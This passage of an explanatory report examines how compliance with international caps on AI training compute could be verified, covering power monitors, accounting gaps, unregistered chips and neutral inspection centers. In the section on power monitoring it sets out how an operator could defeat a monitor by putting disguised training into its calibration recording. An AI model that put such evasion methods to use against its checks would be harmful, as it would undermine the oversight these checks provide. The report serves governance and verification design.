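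A third approach checks whether the chips' electrical activity looks like the work the operator declared. Kimpson's monitor of a chip's electric current is a small-scale version. It detected, usually within three seconds, all 188 episodes in which an operator hid training between periods of inference, and it gave one false alarm in nearly nine hours.

The same experiment showed how an operator could defeat the monitor. When the recording of permitted work left out idle time, the monitor raised the alarm almost continuously whenever the chip was idle, so the verifier would have known something was wrong. Including training in the recording was more dangerous, because adding 90 seconds of it to the 28 minutes that Kimpson used to set the alarm level made the monitor miss one form of disguised training completely. The monitor still caught undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on permitted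 work, so a simple test wouldn't have revealed the problem. Inspectors would therefore need to control what ran on the chip during the recording.

AI chips also do work unrelated to AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling. Operators could move such work to ordinary chips. If they don't, the verifier could re-run samples of it, as it would for training.

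### How much can go missing

If a fleet of chips performs 10^28 operations a year and the verifier can account for only 99 percent of them, the missing 10^26 operations are enough for one training run at a cap of 10^26. The smaller the cap is relative to the fleet's total, the more complete the accounts have to be.

The world's actual fleet is much larger. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each one performed like an H100 at 40 percent utilization, which is a rough assumption, together they would do about 2.5 × 10^29 operations a year. The table gives the unexplained share that would be enough for one run at the cap:

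| Cap on one run | Fleet performing 10^28 operations a year | Fleet performing 2.5 × 10^29 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 10 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 10^26 | 1 percent | 0.04 percent |
| 10^25 | 0.1 percent | 0.004 percent |
| 10^24 | 0.01 percent | 0.0004 percent |

By comparison, mistaking 50 percent utilization for 40 percent left a fifth of the computing unexplained. Across the smaller fleet, that would be enough for twenty runs of 10^26 operations. Combining the three kinds of check might narrow the gap, but nobody has shown that it can reduce it to a few hundredths of a percent. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared use. They aim to catch work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. At 40 percent utilization, 5,000 H100s would do about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so a cap of 10^24 operations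 would be far below the scale the scheme is designed to detect.

The table gives the worst case. Missing operations scattered over hundreds of sites with slow connections might be impossible to combine into one run, and much of the gap may be measurement error. But a run can continue from one year to the next. If 0.5 percent of the smaller fleet's operations go missing every year, a developer could finish a run of 10^26 operations in two years, so the verifier would have to add up the missing operations across years.

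Nuclear inspectors have also struggled with small percentage errors in large totals. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its accounts are off by 1 percent, or 80 kg. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces an estimate by the Natural Resources Defense Council that 1 to 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium is enough for a bomb of 1 to 20 kt, depending on the yield and the builder's skill. Even at 6 kg per bomb, an error of 80 kg could hide enough for 13 bombs. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned in 1990 whether IAEA safeguards at such plants were effective. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls Miller's paper seminal and warns the agency against neglecting basic material accounting at declared sites. Nuclear inspectors can take a new physical inventory when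 the accounts don't balance, although it is slow and expensive. But computing operations can't be stored and counted again later, so a verifier of training compute has only the records, the sensor readings and whatever models the developer kept.

A ban on training faces the same difficulty if the chips may still be used for inference. Such a ban is a cap of zero, so any gap in the accounts could hide a violation, and the parties would have to agree on a size below which they would not look for training runs. Only a complete shutdown avoids the need to account for operations.

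### Chips outside the register

The accounts cover only registered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that most of the proposed measures were for controlling chips the verifier already knows about. Fewer of the measures were for detecting hidden chips, the part of verification that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first as the cap falls.

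Koopmanschap and Barten cite two counts by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to their owners but located only 15 percent in specific data centers. Its researchers were looking for large sites and used public sources, so inspectors with legal powers would find more. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, about 1.1 million were in the total for China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. If 100,000 of them performed like H100s at 40 percent utilization, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

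Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but might miss smaller ones. A hidden 10-megawatt site would need more than nine months to perform 10^26 operations, about 29 days for 10^25 and less than three days for 10^24. The lower the cap, the less time the verifier has to find the site by other means, such as intelligence or an informant, before the site exceeds the cap.

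New chips are easier to control because the supply chain is narrow enough for inspectors to follow each one from the factory. If that works, finding hidden chips is mainly a problem at the start of an agreement, when owners decide what to register.

The people involved in a large run could also expose it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. Even an employee who doesn't know about a violation may know something that conflicts with the declaration. But Baker and colleagues warn that a government could share the secret with only a small group of loyal staff, and that AI may reduce the number of engineers a run needs.

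### Checking without seeing the secrets

A verifier that re-runs a company's training needs its weights, data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes doing the checks in a neutral data center that both sides inspect and guard. The need to protect secrets also limited what CORRTEX recorders could collect, but a verifier of training needs far more information than a verifier of nuclear yields did.

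While the machines at the developer's own site work, they or devices on the network would produce cryptographic commitments. These are short strings calculated from the data, which reveal nothing about it but would no longer match if the developer changed it. Later, the developer brings the data to the neutral center, where computers confirm that it matches the commitments, run the agreed tests and report only the result, which could be as little as a yes or a no.

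Neither side could take anything into or out of the center without the other's agreement, and each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the center's memory if someone attacked it. Harack and colleagues think a neutral country would probably be the best host. If an automatic test raised a suspicion, human assessors might look at part of the data and report a single judgment. Because the assessors' memories can't be wiped, the developer might want to stop them from working for a government or a leading AI company for some years. In the extreme case, they would have to live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

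The commitments are only as reliable as the equipment that makes them. Some AI chips have built-in security features that could make these commitments, but such features have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020, and that 55 weaknesses came to light in 2024 in comparable technologies from Intel and AMD.

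Cankaya and colleagues avoid relying on the chips by using a device that sits on the cables between a data center and the outside world. The device makes a commitment for everything that passes through. The verifier receives only the commitments, and the developer can watch the same line to make sure nothing else gets out. The device also removes features of the traffic, such as its exact timing, that a cheater could use to send hidden messages.

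The device is meant to stop the developer from getting the finished model out of the building, and it works only if guards or cameras also prevent anyone from carrying the model out on a drive. It can't detect an illegal run that stays inside. Recording the traffic between the chips would reveal more, but that traffic could fill a one-terabyte drive in a tenth of a second to ten seconds at each monitoring point, so the verifier would have to sample it. Keeping the prompts and answers from inference costs far less, around 0.01 percent of the cost of producing them.

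### What exists now

No international agreement in force in December 2026 appears to cap training compute. The thresholds in EU and California law depend on developers' own figures. Neither law creates a register of chips or requires developers to account for the rest of their computing. A regulator can therefore question a declared total but has no records in which to look for an undeclared run.

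*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests, as a modest first step, that cloud companies report twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or an approved auditor. They would report the total operations each customer had used, with billing and utilization records as evidence. Because customers could split their work among several providers, the providers would also need to share information. These reports would show which customers had used enough computing for a large training run, but not whether they had carried one out. They also wouldn't cover developers that own their chips.

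Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data center computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They think engineers could design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months, whereas new security features inside chips would take several years to spread. The neutral data center may be the hardest part. They write that construction could start immediately, but that there is no publicly known robust solution to its security problems.

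The published costs cover only parts of a system. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million inadequately secured H100s would cost about $120 billion. Monitoring existing chips from outside would avoid that expense but might take millions of sensors. When Baker and colleagues wrote in early 2025, most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work. They expected the technical checks to remain open to evasion until that changed, although interviews and whistleblower programs could start sooner.

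Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about registered chips, partly because inspectors would have a fallback. If they can't establish what a site is doing, they can cut its power and check that it stays off. In effect, the parties would replace the cap with a shutdown at that site. Users would lose everything else the site was doing, which might make governments reluctant to use the fallback or to sign the agreement.

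Accounting also gets harder over time, because algorithmic progress may force the parties to lower the cap while the world's stock of chips keeps growing. If the cap fell to a third of its level and the number of chips doubled, the share of computing that could safely go unaccounted for would fall to a sixth of what it was. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while others prepare defenses.
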